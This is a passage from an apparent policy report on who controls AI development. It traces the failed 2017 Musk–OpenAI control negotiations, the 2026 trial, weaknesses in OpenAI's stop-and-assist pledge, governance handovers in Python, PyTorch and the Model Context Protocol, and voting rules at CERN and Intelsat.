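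*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the other founders proposed equal shares, possibly with extra equity for anyone who invested cash. Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the plan. Altman told the jury that he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever, whose work he thought Musk undervalued. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also reports Altman's complaint that Musk didn't understand how much the team's spirit mattered.

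Board seats mattered more than shares because the founders intended the board to hold all the power. Under a proposal in early September, Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was greater. On 13 September he asked for four seats for himself and one for each of his three co-founders. Three seats against their three would have let him block decisions but not make them, while a fourth would have given him a majority.

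Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 directors, or more likely 16 if it would decide the fate of the world. He would appoint only a quarter of a 16-member board, which he called his minimum comfort level.

Musk's own voting rule made that growth uncertain. A new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a candidate. Since Musk would appoint four, he could hold the board at seven and keep his majority indefinitely. His email set no deadline for expanding the board. The same voting rule applied to removing directors, so it would at least have stopped his majority from dismissing the other founders.

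At the trial, Musk said he had meant his control to be temporary. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reported that he cited Tesla as a comparison, where his stake fell from a majority to about 15% as the company took on shareholders. Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but had refused to sign a contract to that effect.

Musk's later behaviour gives some support to both sides. His stake in Tesla shrank, but in 2024 he asked for about 25% of its votes, the same share he had called his minimum in 2017. At SpaceX he has kept a large majority of the votes. His co-founders could not have known any of this, but they could see that the proposal did not force him to give up control.

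They also asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died. According to Altman, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much, but that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman called the exchange "hair-raising". Although a founder's death is one of the easiest events to plan for, the proposal apparently made no provision for it.

### Why the talks failed

Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. On 20 September, Sutskever emailed both men on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded Musk that Musk had claimed to hate being a chief executive, yet insisted on the post so that everyone would know who was in charge. He told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why the title mattered so much to Altman, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed.

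They objected mainly to the structure, which gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want such control, but they had concluded from the negotiations that it was extremely important to him. They feared that he would keep it as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They pointed out that he worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating an AGI dictatorship. They shared that worry, but did not think it justified building a company in which Musk could do the same.

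Musk had apparently argued that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed, because once it was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. A threat to leave did overturn a board's decision in 2023, but it came from nearly the entire staff. Three co-founders leaving in 2017 would have had far less backing.

In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves "easily firable", to keep working with Musk. They admitted that they had not pressed him on control because they had been thinking about their financial returns over the next two or three years.

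Musk ended the talks within minutes. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he refused to keep funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, according to the emails from court records published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

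Musk gave the jury a different explanation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he saw the email as the "final straw" because the others had gone back on what they had agreed. He thought they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible.

Both accounts can be partly true. Sutskever confirmed in his email that he and Brockman were about to make a final commitment when they changed their minds, so Musk had some reason to feel misled. They also cared about their equity. But neither fact is an answer to their objection that one person could end up controlling AGI.

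In early October, Musk offered to continue with the nonprofit on new terms. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. They never accepted. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and the terms would have tied them to it while Musk remained free to start a competitor.

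### The proposal to join Tesla

Musk then argued that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, which would have given OpenAI a budget of about $1 billion immediately and more later, and could have built the hardware it needed. Altman might have gained some influence in return. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026), Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat was "on the table" for Altman around late 2017.

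One board seat would not have let Altman direct OpenAI's research or block a release. Under the terms they had rejected in September, the co-founders would at least have had three of seven board seats in a company devoted to AGI, whereas at Tesla they would have managed one division of a car company. Sutskever had already objected in September to having Tesla buy the chip company Cerebras for them, because Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission. The same objection applied more strongly to merging OpenAI itself into Tesla.

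In November, Brockman ranked their options in his journal, from most to least preferred: a public benefit corporation with suitable controls, the nonprofit with plenty of money, Tesla, and quitting to start something new. The group also considered removing Musk from OpenAI's board, but Sutskever felt that this would be morally wrong. They decided to try to raise money for the nonprofit and persuade Musk to stay.

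By the end of January 2018, Musk was saying that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February and planned to pursue AGI at Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 without him, and in 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it.

Musk reasoned much as the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict. He feared that Google would win and wanted to combine two weaker projects to catch up. In the model, a pursuer that closes the gap makes the leader less careful, so his plan could have increased the danger even if it had worked. Its failure eventually added another competitor and left him and Altman as enemies. More teams and greater enmity both usually raise the risk in the model.

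### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business with Microsoft's help. He sought up to $134 billion in damages and asked the court to remove both men from their posts and reverse the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. OpenAI replied that Musk had sued to hold back a competitor. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

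On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Both of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, therefore failed.

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

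Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge considered the timing a question of fact and thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn such findings, so Musk may find it difficult to win.

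The trial produced better evidence about the 2017 talks than outsiders usually get about a failed merger, because lawyers for each side could question the other's witnesses. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and conceded that this applied to xAI.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI's directors considered a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, after they dismissed Altman. The board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to a person with direct knowledge cited by Palazzolo in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Sutskever, who was one of the directors, later recalled in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

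A merger had obvious attractions for a board in that position. The board needed leaders who could run an AGI company, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until 2020. Both organisations had also committed to developing AI safely, so they were probably less hostile to each other than most rivals are.

But the directors could promise Anthropic much less than they formally controlled. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to follow Altman to Microsoft, Anthropic would have acquired the company's legal rights but few of the people who knew how to use them. The number of competitors would not have fallen either, because Altman's team at Microsoft would have replaced OpenAI.

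The board also had little time. In 2017 the founders had negotiated for about six weeks without settling who would control one small company. In 2023 the board would have had to combine two much larger companies in less than a week, while trying to persuade its own employees to stay. A merger meant to make development safer needs the consent of the staff who do the work, and a board is unlikely to win that consent during a staff revolt.

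### The stop-and-assist pledge

A promise to help a rival can relieve the same pressure as a merger without anyone having to decide who will run the combined company. OpenAI made such a promise, the stop-and-assist pledge, in its 2018 charter. It undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did.

In the earlier example of five teams, the leader was 0.3 ahead of the second team and the chance of disaster was 70%. If the second team kept such a pledge and withdrew, the leader's nearest rival would be 0.8 behind, and the risk would fall to 20%. A merger of the first two teams had the same effect. The pledge would reduce the risk only if the leader knew in advance that the second team would withdraw. Otherwise the leader would keep cutting corners to stay ahead.

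OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a fairly demanding definition, and people could disagree about what counts as "most" such work. The trigger is even harder to apply because it requires forecasting when another developer will meet the definition. If OpenAI waited until everyone agreed that a rival had succeeded, the rival would no longer need its help.

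The charter does not specify who makes that forecast or who decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI's leaders would presumably make both judgments, and they could avoid the obligation by deciding that either condition is unmet. The words "typical" and "might be" also let them choose a different trigger.

"Assisting" could cover anything from answering a few technical questions to handing over model weights and data centres. OpenAI could keep its promise with a small sacrifice, such as lending the leading project a dozen safety researchers, or a large one, such as giving it most of OpenAI's computing power. Giving the computing power would speed the project up considerably, but it would also require OpenAI's leaders to give up their say over how those chips are used.

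The phrase "stop competing" is no clearer. OpenAI could stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones, and it would still have revenue to pay its staff and suppliers. If it kept improving those models for customers, the leading project might reasonably doubt that OpenAI had stopped competing.

The rival would have to agree too. It might refuse help from a company it distrusted, or fear that visiting researchers would take its ideas back to their own company. Competition law could also limit what two large companies may arrange.

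Enforcement is the weakest part of the pledge. OpenAI's charter states principles and does not name a rival that could claim the promised help. A rival could enforce a detailed agreement once both companies had signed it, but OpenAI would first have to accept that the pledge's trigger applied. The OpenAI Foundation could insist on compliance by replacing the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware might also argue that breaking the pledge violated OpenAI's mission, but they would have to rely on difficult technical forecasts.

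Musk's lawsuit illustrates how timing could also make a stop-and-assist pledge hard to enforce. A court can dismiss a claim filed too late, so it has to know roughly when the alleged wrong occurred. A company breaks such a pledge by continuing to work, and there may be no single day on which it clearly should have stopped. A challenger who sued early would struggle to prove that the trigger had been met, while one who waited for better evidence might miss the filing deadline.

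The pledge's status became less certain in 2026. OpenAI published a set of principles in April that omits the pledge, but in June its website still carried the charter with the pledge intact. The omission did not cancel the pledge, so it still formally stood then. But if OpenAI no longer considers the pledge a priority, a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

### When two labs each think they are ahead

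Suppose two labs, North and South, have both made OpenAI's pledge and regard each other as safety-conscious. North's leaders give their own lab a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and South a 45% chance. South's leaders believe the reverse. Neither lab thinks its rival has passed 50%, so neither stops competing. Each thinks it has passed 50% itself, so each expects the other to help and can sincerely accuse the other of breaking its promise.

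The pledge still wouldn't apply if North's leaders were more optimistic about both labs. If they gave themselves an 80% chance of success and South 70%, South would have a better-than-even chance in their view. But they would still expect to reach AGI first, and the pledge only covers a project that comes close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI had omitted those words, both labs would have to stop and assist each other, which would leave no project to assist.

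The two labs could ask an independent panel to inspect both and make the forecast. Suppose the panel gives South a 60% chance and North 50%, so that North should withdraw. If North's leaders had made the forecast themselves, they could have avoided having to withdraw by underestimating South's chances by just ten percentage points. They could easily make that mistake, because they have seen their own unreleased models but not South's. South's leaders haven't seen North's either, so both labs will tend to err in their own favour.

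With more labs, the trigger can fail even if everybody forecasts perfectly. Suppose five labs each have an independent 45% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%, but no lab has passed 50%, so nobody has to stop. In reality, their chances would depend partly on the same discoveries, which would lower the 95%, but the trigger could still fail.

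A better trigger would be the chance that at least one lab succeeds. Once that passed 50%, the other labs would assist whichever one the panel ranked first. With five equally matched labs, this would happen when each had a chance of only about 13%, leaving more time to negotiate what assistance should involve. But four companies would have to withdraw in favour of one that was barely ahead, and they would probably demand a share of its profits and some say in how it used AGI.

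If the panel published its ranking, every lab would learn how close its rivals were, which would make the race more dangerous if some labs then refused to stop. The panel could keep the ranking secret until the trigger applied, and the labs could sign binding agreements before anyone knew who would benefit. A lab that doesn't know whether it will give or receive help has more reason to accept fair terms.

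Even a pledge with a well-designed trigger would apply only to rivals that the lab considered value-aligned. Races are most dangerous between labs that distrust each other, and those labs are the least likely to consider each other value-aligned. After nearly a decade of dispute with Musk, OpenAI would have to accept that his project was safety-conscious before it owed him any help.

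## How a project passes from one leader to an elected body

Companies unwilling to help a rival might still share control within their own projects. No leading AI company has yet passed its founder's powers to an elected body, but some open-source software projects have. Their members usually debate in public and publish their votes, so outsiders can follow a handover in detail.

### Python without its founder

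Guido van Rossum created Python, the language researchers use to write most AI software, and had the final say over it for nearly three decades. Anyone who wanted to change the language wrote a Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP). Van Rossum then accepted or rejected it, or chose someone else to decide.

Guido van Rossum resigned as Python's leader on 12 July 2018, after a dispute over PEP 572, a proposal to let programmers name a value in the middle of a longer expression. Edge's *Python post-Guido* (2018) describes enormous discussions on two mailing lists, in which people repeated the same objections without reading the replies, and two polls that went against the idea. Van Rossum, who had co-written the proposal, got it accepted anyway. Hardy's *Transfer of power* (2018) quotes his resignation email, in which he wrote, "I don't ever want to have to fight so hard for a PEP".

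Van Rossum named no successor. Some colleagues hoped he would at least choose between rival plans for governing the project, but he wanted to stay out of that decision too. If he had picked the new system, it would have rested on the authority he was giving up. The core developers, the volunteers trusted to change Python's code, were left with no procedure for deciding on language changes and no procedure for adopting one.

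Python's core developers invited proposals for a new system of governance and put them to a vote. They could not agree on what made a core developer "active", so they let all of them vote. The project kept running in the meantime. According to Brett Cannon's *An update on Python's governance*, it had not needed van Rossum for its daily work for quite a long time, and the core developers already voted on new colleagues. Core developer Raymond Hettinger suggested putting off major language changes for a while, which a mature programming language can easily do. Python went more than six months without a working procedure for approving such changes, a gap that would do much more harm to an AGI developer racing a rival.

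### The vote for a steering council

Python's core developers ranked seven governance proposals in a December 2018 vote. The winner, PEP 8016, proposed an elected council of five. The table lists the other six in the order they finished, with the head-to-head counts from the official results, *Python governance vote (December 2018)*.

| Rival proposal | Who would decide | Preferred PEP 8016 | Preferred the rival |
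|---|---|---|---|
| PEP 8012 | The community, with no leader or council | 40 | 22 |
| PEP 8011 | Three leaders | 37 | 20 |
| PEP 8015 | Teams, with a committee to settle procedures | 41 | 18 |
| PEP 8014 | General agreement, as judged by a council of elders | 50 | 9 |
| PEP 8010 | One technical leader | 44 | 15 |
| PEP 8013 | A council from outside the core team | 55 | 6 |

PEP 8016 was a Condorcet winner, beating every alternative head-to-head. The core developers showed little interest in replacing van Rossum with another single leader. They liked a council of outsiders even less, preferring further discussion to it by 32 votes to 29.

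The published ballots show stronger support for PEP 8016 than Cannon suggested when he guessed that it had won because it was most people's second or third choice. Of the 62 voters, 18 ranked it alone in first place, compared with 12 each for PEP 8011 and PEP 8012. Two more tied it for first, and another 28 ranked it second or third. It would probably also have won if each voter had chosen only one proposal, but with less than a third of the vote. The rankings also showed that 48 voters had it in their top three, which gave the new council a better claim to speak for the project.

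Turnout was reasonable, at 62 of the 94 authorised voters. Turnout matters in a case like this because the vote was the only source of the new system's authority, and the losing side could have questioned the result if few people had voted.

### The rules in PEP 13

In *PEP 8016*, Smith and Stufft (2018) gave "Be boring" as a main goal. They did not consider themselves experts in governance and saw no reason to experiment on Python, so they copied much of their text from Django, an established open-source project for building websites. Their rules became Python's *PEP 13* (2018), which is still in force with small amendments.

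The steering council has five members. It can accept or reject proposals, enforce the code of conduct and delegate its powers. It decides by a majority of the members who do not abstain. The core team elects a new council after each main release of the language, which now happens about once a year. A core team member must nominate each candidate, but candidates can come from outside the team.

At most two council members may work for the same employer. Łukasz Langa, a Python core developer, warned in 2018 that with a council of three, a company could take over the language's design by employing two of them. On a council of five, two colleagues need a third vote if everyone takes part, but they can win alone if two of the other three abstain. The limit applies only to the council, so a company could still employ a large part of the core team and help elect people who agreed with it.

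The core team can dismiss one member or the whole council. One core team member calls for a vote of no confidence, and a second must support it within a week. The motion passes if two-thirds of voters agree. If 69 people voted, as they did in the first council election, 46 could remove the entire council. Changing PEP 13 also takes two-thirds of the votes in the core team, so the council cannot do it alone.

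The council has some power over the core team that elects it. It can veto new members, and four of the five council members can expel an existing one. A council that feared defeat could therefore try to expel its critics. PEP 13 suspends the power of expulsion during a no-confidence vote, so critics are safest once they have publicly called for one and a second person has supported the call.

These rules moved control over successors and the charter from one person to the electorate. The public shareholders of SpaceX and Anthropic have no comparable power over the founders.

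### The influence van Rossum kept

Van Rossum stood for the first council in early 2019 and came first, with 45 votes from the 69 people who took part (Smith and Durbin, 2019, *PEP 8100*). Cannon received 44, and the other three winners received between 25 and 33. Three of the 17 candidates came from outside the electorate, and all three lost. Edge (2019), in *Python elects a steering council*, concluded that the voters had largely chosen the status quo.

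Van Rossum was back among Python's leaders less than seven months after resigning. He now had one vote in five, and the core team could remove him. His influence had shrunk less than his formal power, since colleagues who had followed his judgement for decades were unlikely to ignore it.

Van Rossum withdrew from the next election, at the end of 2019. In a discussion of his *Steering Council nomination*, he wrote that council work felt more like a chore than fun. He recommended three sitting members, Barry Warsaw, Brett Cannon and Carol Willing, for continuity. All three won, according to Python's *PEP 8101*, though they might well have won without his recommendation. He could still influence the language, and he offered to answer the council's questions and decide individual proposals, but he could now make those decisions only if the council asked him to.

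Cannon said that van Rossum had provided a final ruling when people disagreed and a consistent sense of how the language should feel. That sense was harder to replace. PEP 8016 gave the elected council the power to make final rulings at once, but left it to work out the rest. When the council took office in February 2019, Python still had no working process for approving language changes. Losing the founder's judgment would be more serious in an AGI project whose founder was also the main judge of which research to pursue, because electing a committee would not give its members the founder's understanding.

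Python was also an easier case because van Rossum had never held all eight of the powers that an AGI founder may hold. The Python Software Foundation, a charity, managed the project's money and legal rights. Most contributors were volunteers or worked for other companies, so he could not hire or fire them, and he did not control their access to computers. The handover mainly concerned the direction of the language, the choice of successors and the rules.

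An elected body also needs enough people willing to serve. Seventeen people stood in the first election, but only six stood for the five seats in the vote for the 2026 term, according to *Steering Council election* (2025), so voters could reject only one candidate. Warsaw, who sat on the first council, is also on the 2026 council. The council has no term limits, so a small group can hold power for years without breaking any rule if few others volunteer.

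### PyTorch's move to a foundation

A company can also give a project to a foundation, but the foundation may take over little of the decision-making. Meta started PyTorch, which researchers use to build and train neural networks, in 2016. In 2022, it moved the project to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that houses many open-source projects (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation*). Representatives of AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia formed the governing board.

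The board handles business matters such as marketing, conferences and training. Technical decisions stayed with the people who already made them, and Meta said the move would not change the code or its technical governance. According to a 2023 version of PyTorch's rules, this separation stops any company from buying influence over technical decisions. No company has reserved seats among the maintainers, who approve changes to the code, and maintainers keep their role when they change jobs.

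This separation protects the project from its sponsors, but it also protects the existing hierarchy. Under the same rules, a small group of core maintainers oversees the project, and a lead core maintainer decides matters they cannot settle. The lead also confirms and removes core maintainers. Three-quarters of the core maintainers can remove the lead, and the group then elects a replacement by ranked vote.

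Meta employees held most of the core maintainer posts for some time. When *Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki are now PyTorch Core Maintainers* announced two appointments, five of the seven core maintainers worked at Meta. If all seven counted toward the vote, removing the lead would have taken six votes, so the lead and one ally could have blocked it. According to the 2023 rules, adding a change to the code also still involved a system that only Meta employees could trigger, even though a foundation now owned the project.

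In one later case, a maintainer's position did prove independent of his employer. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators and its lead core maintainer, announced in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that he was leaving Meta. PyTorch's maintainer list still named him as lead in April 2026, five months later, so the post had not gone back to Meta when he left. After he asked to step down, the core maintainers met on 2 May and elected Desmaison to replace him, according to *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. PyTorch's June 2026 list confirms the change.

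That succession was decided by election, but the only voters were a handful of people whom earlier leads had largely approved. In Python, about a hundred core developers could vote on the leadership, and an incumbent leader could not unilaterally remove them.

### Who appoints the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic made a similar transfer in December 2025, when it donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard it had introduced a year earlier for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced that MCP would go to a new Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had already adopted the standard. Anthropic said that MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged".

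The Model Context Protocol has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Under the project's rules as of early December 2026, they can veto any decision by other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers who steer the standard. The project's *Contributor ladder* describes their role as "held for life" and allows each of them to use these powers alone, so either could dismiss a core maintainer.

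Lead maintainers also appoint the replacement when one of them leaves. If no lead maintainer is left, the core maintainers have 30 days to choose one. Soria Parra (2025), in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, considered an open election but rejected it because it could be slow and disruptive at a critical time. Letting incumbents pick the next leader settled in advance a question that van Rossum had left open, and spared MCP the kind of leadership gap Python went through.

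Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026. Soria Parra announced the change in Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026), along with Clare Liguori of Amazon's promotion to core maintainer, and wrote that the governance model was meant to keep any one person from becoming a bottleneck. Adding a second lead reduces the dependence on one person but doesn't give anyone else a way to overrule the leads.

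The table compares the three projects, using the 2023 rules for PyTorch.

| | Python | PyTorch | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Council of five | Lead core maintainer | Lead maintainers |
| Who chooses the leaders | Core team, about once a year | Core maintainers, when the post is vacant | Remaining lead maintainers |
| Who can vote them out | Two-thirds of core team voters | Three-quarters of core maintainers | The rules provide no such vote |
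| Limit on one employer | Two of five council seats | None | None |

Neither the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board nor its technical committee appoints MCP's maintainers. The foundation's highest level of membership has a list price of $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the board, with influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. All eight places at this level are taken. The board appointed the technical committee, which has one representative from each of these members and reviews projects that want to join.

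Anthropic gave up some control over MCP's rules. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to them, but two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses the standard. If both leads want a change, they need the support of four of the six other core maintainers. Those six include people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, so Anthropic cannot rewrite the rules in its own favour on its own. However, a lead can dismiss a core maintainer shortly before the vote, which weakens this protection.

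Anthropic's rivals can also check the leads, because MCP is valuable only while those rivals keep using it. If the leads favoured Anthropic's products too openly, Google or OpenAI could stop supporting new versions. That threat may be enough for a technical standard that works best when everyone shares it. But a company that gave an AGI model to a foundation on the same terms would still have its own people in charge of the model.

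### OpenCog and its designer

In the 2000s, Ben Goertzel's company Novamente was developing a proprietary system intended to reach general intelligence by combining several kinds of AI, including logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. Goertzel tried to open up AGI research in 2008, when he and his colleagues released part of the system's code as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project that anyone could join.

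This changed who could use and modify the code. A researcher no longer needed a job at Novamente to study it, and a contributor who disagreed with Goertzel could keep working on a copy. It had much less effect on who decided what the system was for. Goertzel had designed the plan for how its parts would work together to produce general intelligence, and he remained the main person explaining the plan, recruiting for it and looking for money. Other people could improve the reasoning software or the shared memory without knowing whether the whole design would work.

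OpenCog therefore resembled the hypothetical company described earlier, whose lead designer owned 10% but was the only one who understood the architecture. A foundation or an elected council could have taken over Goertzel's formal authority, but its members would still have needed him to judge most proposals about the overall design. To share that authority in practice, OpenCog would have needed several senior researchers who understood the design and could test it themselves.

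The project also depended on its funders. Volunteers can maintain a code library in their spare time, but building a complete AGI system takes full-time staff, and whoever pays them influences what they build. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a network for trading AI services, which supported a rewrite of OpenCog called Hyperon and later joined a larger alliance. Linas Vepstas, a long-standing contributor, continued to develop the original system's shared memory. The open licence let him do this without Goertzel's approval, but it did not entitle him to any of Hyperon's budget.

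### What happens when the main developers leave

Many open-source projects depend on even fewer people than OpenCog did. In 2019 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues published a study of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 315 of them, or about 16%, the few developers on whom the project depended had all left. New developers had taken over and revived 128 of those projects, or 41%.

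The researchers studied the loss of main developers, who were not always founders, and did not compare elected councils with single leaders. The results therefore cannot show whether a council would have saved the other 187 projects. They do suggest that van Rossum's departure went unusually well, probably because nearly a hundred people already had the right to change Python's code.

Most of the rescuers told Avelino and colleagues that they had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Two of their main difficulties were finding time and getting permission to change the official copy of the code, which the departed developers often still controlled. A project can make a handover easier by giving several people that permission while the founder is still there.

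### Copying the code as a check on leaders

If a leader refuses to share that permission, developers can fork the project, meaning they copy the code and continue without him. The threat of a fork restrains leaders even if nobody carries it out, because a leader who ignores his contributors may end up in charge of an official version that they have stopped improving.

The company Joyent controlled Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. In late 2014, several leading contributors who were frustrated with slow releases and Joyent's hold over decisions launched a fork called io.js with an open technical committee. The two versions merged under a new foundation in 2015, and the merged project adopted much of the fork's way of working. The contributors won a share in its governance because they had shown they could manage without Joyent.

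How much harm a leader can do before contributors leave depends on what a fork would be worth to them. Suppose a project is worth 100 units to its contributors, and a fork would keep 90 of those but use up 5 in setting up, leaving 85. The contributors will then tolerate bad decisions that lose them up to 15 units, and leave if the losses are any greater. If the fork would keep only 50 and use up 30, it would leave them 20, and they would tolerate losses of up to 80. An open licence is therefore a weak check on a leader if contributors would lose much of the project's value by leaving.

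Leaving a project can be hard for dissenters even when they are free to copy its code. More than 10,000 public servers used MCP when Anthropic donated it. Dissenters could copy the specification in minutes, but their fork would be of little use until the companies running those servers and the applications that connect to them supported it. They would also need a new name if they had no right to the existing one.

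Leaving to start a rival project costs much more in frontier AI. Researchers who leave a company normally have no right to take its code or model weights, and without the weights they have to repeat the training. A group that could raise a tenth of what SpaceX spends on AI computing in a quarter might start a respectable company, but it would begin well behind the project it had left. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, when training a leading model cost far less, and they still had to build their own models and find new investors.

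Published weights reduce this cost but do not remove it. Dissenters could run and adapt the model, and a leader could not take it back. But their version would soon fall behind unless they could pay for the next large training run. The original company could also keep its later models closed, so that the right to fork covered only its older ones.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff came close to forking the project because Microsoft could give them both the technology and the chips. Their threat to leave helped the chief executive defeat the board meant to supervise him. The threat of a fork is a check on whoever the staff oppose, and they may oppose a cautious board more readily than a popular founder.

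Easy forks would also be dangerous in AGI projects. If any unhappy group could leave with the weights, a decision to halt a risky model would bind only those who agreed with it. The most optimistic group could then continue alone, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

A consortium could try to keep the restraint without that danger by making the right to leave conditional. The members might place a copy of the weights with an independent custodian and reserve some computing power. Departing members would get access to both only if a neutral tribunal found that the leader had broken the charter, and they would still have to follow the consortium's safety rules. The leader would then risk losing part of the project by breaking the charter, but a member who had merely lost a vote on releasing a model could not take the weights and release it alone. The custodian would need to control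 the reserved chips as well as the weights, because otherwise the leader could switch off the computers the departing members relied on.

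## How a consortium divides votes, money and results

A custodian who holds a consortium's model weights has to know whose instructions to follow, and the members need to settle that before they disagree. Their agreement has to set how many votes each member has, what share of the votes a proposal needs to pass (the quota), and whether any member can block a proposal alone. It also has to cover what each member pays, who owns the results, who runs the project from day to day, how new members join, and on what terms existing members leave.

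### Equal votes at CERN

CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its Council, except on some programmes that the state does not help to fund. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and decides how many staff the laboratory needs, according to the convention in the UK Treaty Series (1960). A Director-General runs the laboratory and must submit detailed estimates for the next year to the Council by 1 September, under CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*.

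Some decisions need more than a simple majority. According to CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022), the CERN Council needed the support of two-thirds of all member states to approve its finance committee's terms of reference in September 2022. CERN had 23 member states at the time, so 16 had to agree and any eight could block approval. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as Bulgaria.

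Equal votes work at CERN partly because members gain little by outvoting each other. Physicists publish what they find, so a country that loses a vote on the next experiment can still read the results. An AGI project would have model weights to protect and profits to divide, and a government that supplied half the money would have little reason to accept one vote out of 23.

### Votes for investment at Intelsat

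The United States rejected equal votes when it set out to build a global satellite network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per nation. The negotiators based votes on telephone traffic instead. The United States made the most international calls, and its share rose further because long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, also counted. The members of an AGI consortium would probably have a similar argument about how to allocate votes, since money, computing power and chip-making would each favour a different country.

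Governments signed the first terms in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member votes equal to its share of the investment. The United States started with 61%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Fifteen smaller members shared the remaining 18.4%.

On ordinary questions, the United States could outvote all the other members combined. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. The other members had 39% in total, so blocking such a decision required members with more than 26.5% to refuse. Western Europe had 30.5% and could block a decision by voting together, but Britain, France and West Germany could not by themselves.

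The agreement also limited how long a bloc could delay a decision. If the committee had not approved a budget item, a contract or a launch after 60 days, the support the United States needed from other members fell to 8.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could go ahead even if all of Europe objected.

In 1971 the members negotiated permanent terms, which took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) sets out these terms, and the table compares them with the earlier ones.

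| Choice | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote weights | Equal to investment share | Mostly by use of the satellites, up to 40% |
| Quota | A majority; on fourteen matters, the largest member's votes plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Veto | The United States | No single member |
| Contributions | Fixed shares of an estimated $200 million | In proportion to use |
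| Ownership of the satellites | The members, in shares | Intelsat itself |
| Admission | Members of the International Telecommunication Union, on terms the committee sets | Members of the same union |
| Exit | Three months' notice, and a share of existing commitments | The same |
| Daily work | Comsat, an American company | Comsat for up to six years, then a Director General |

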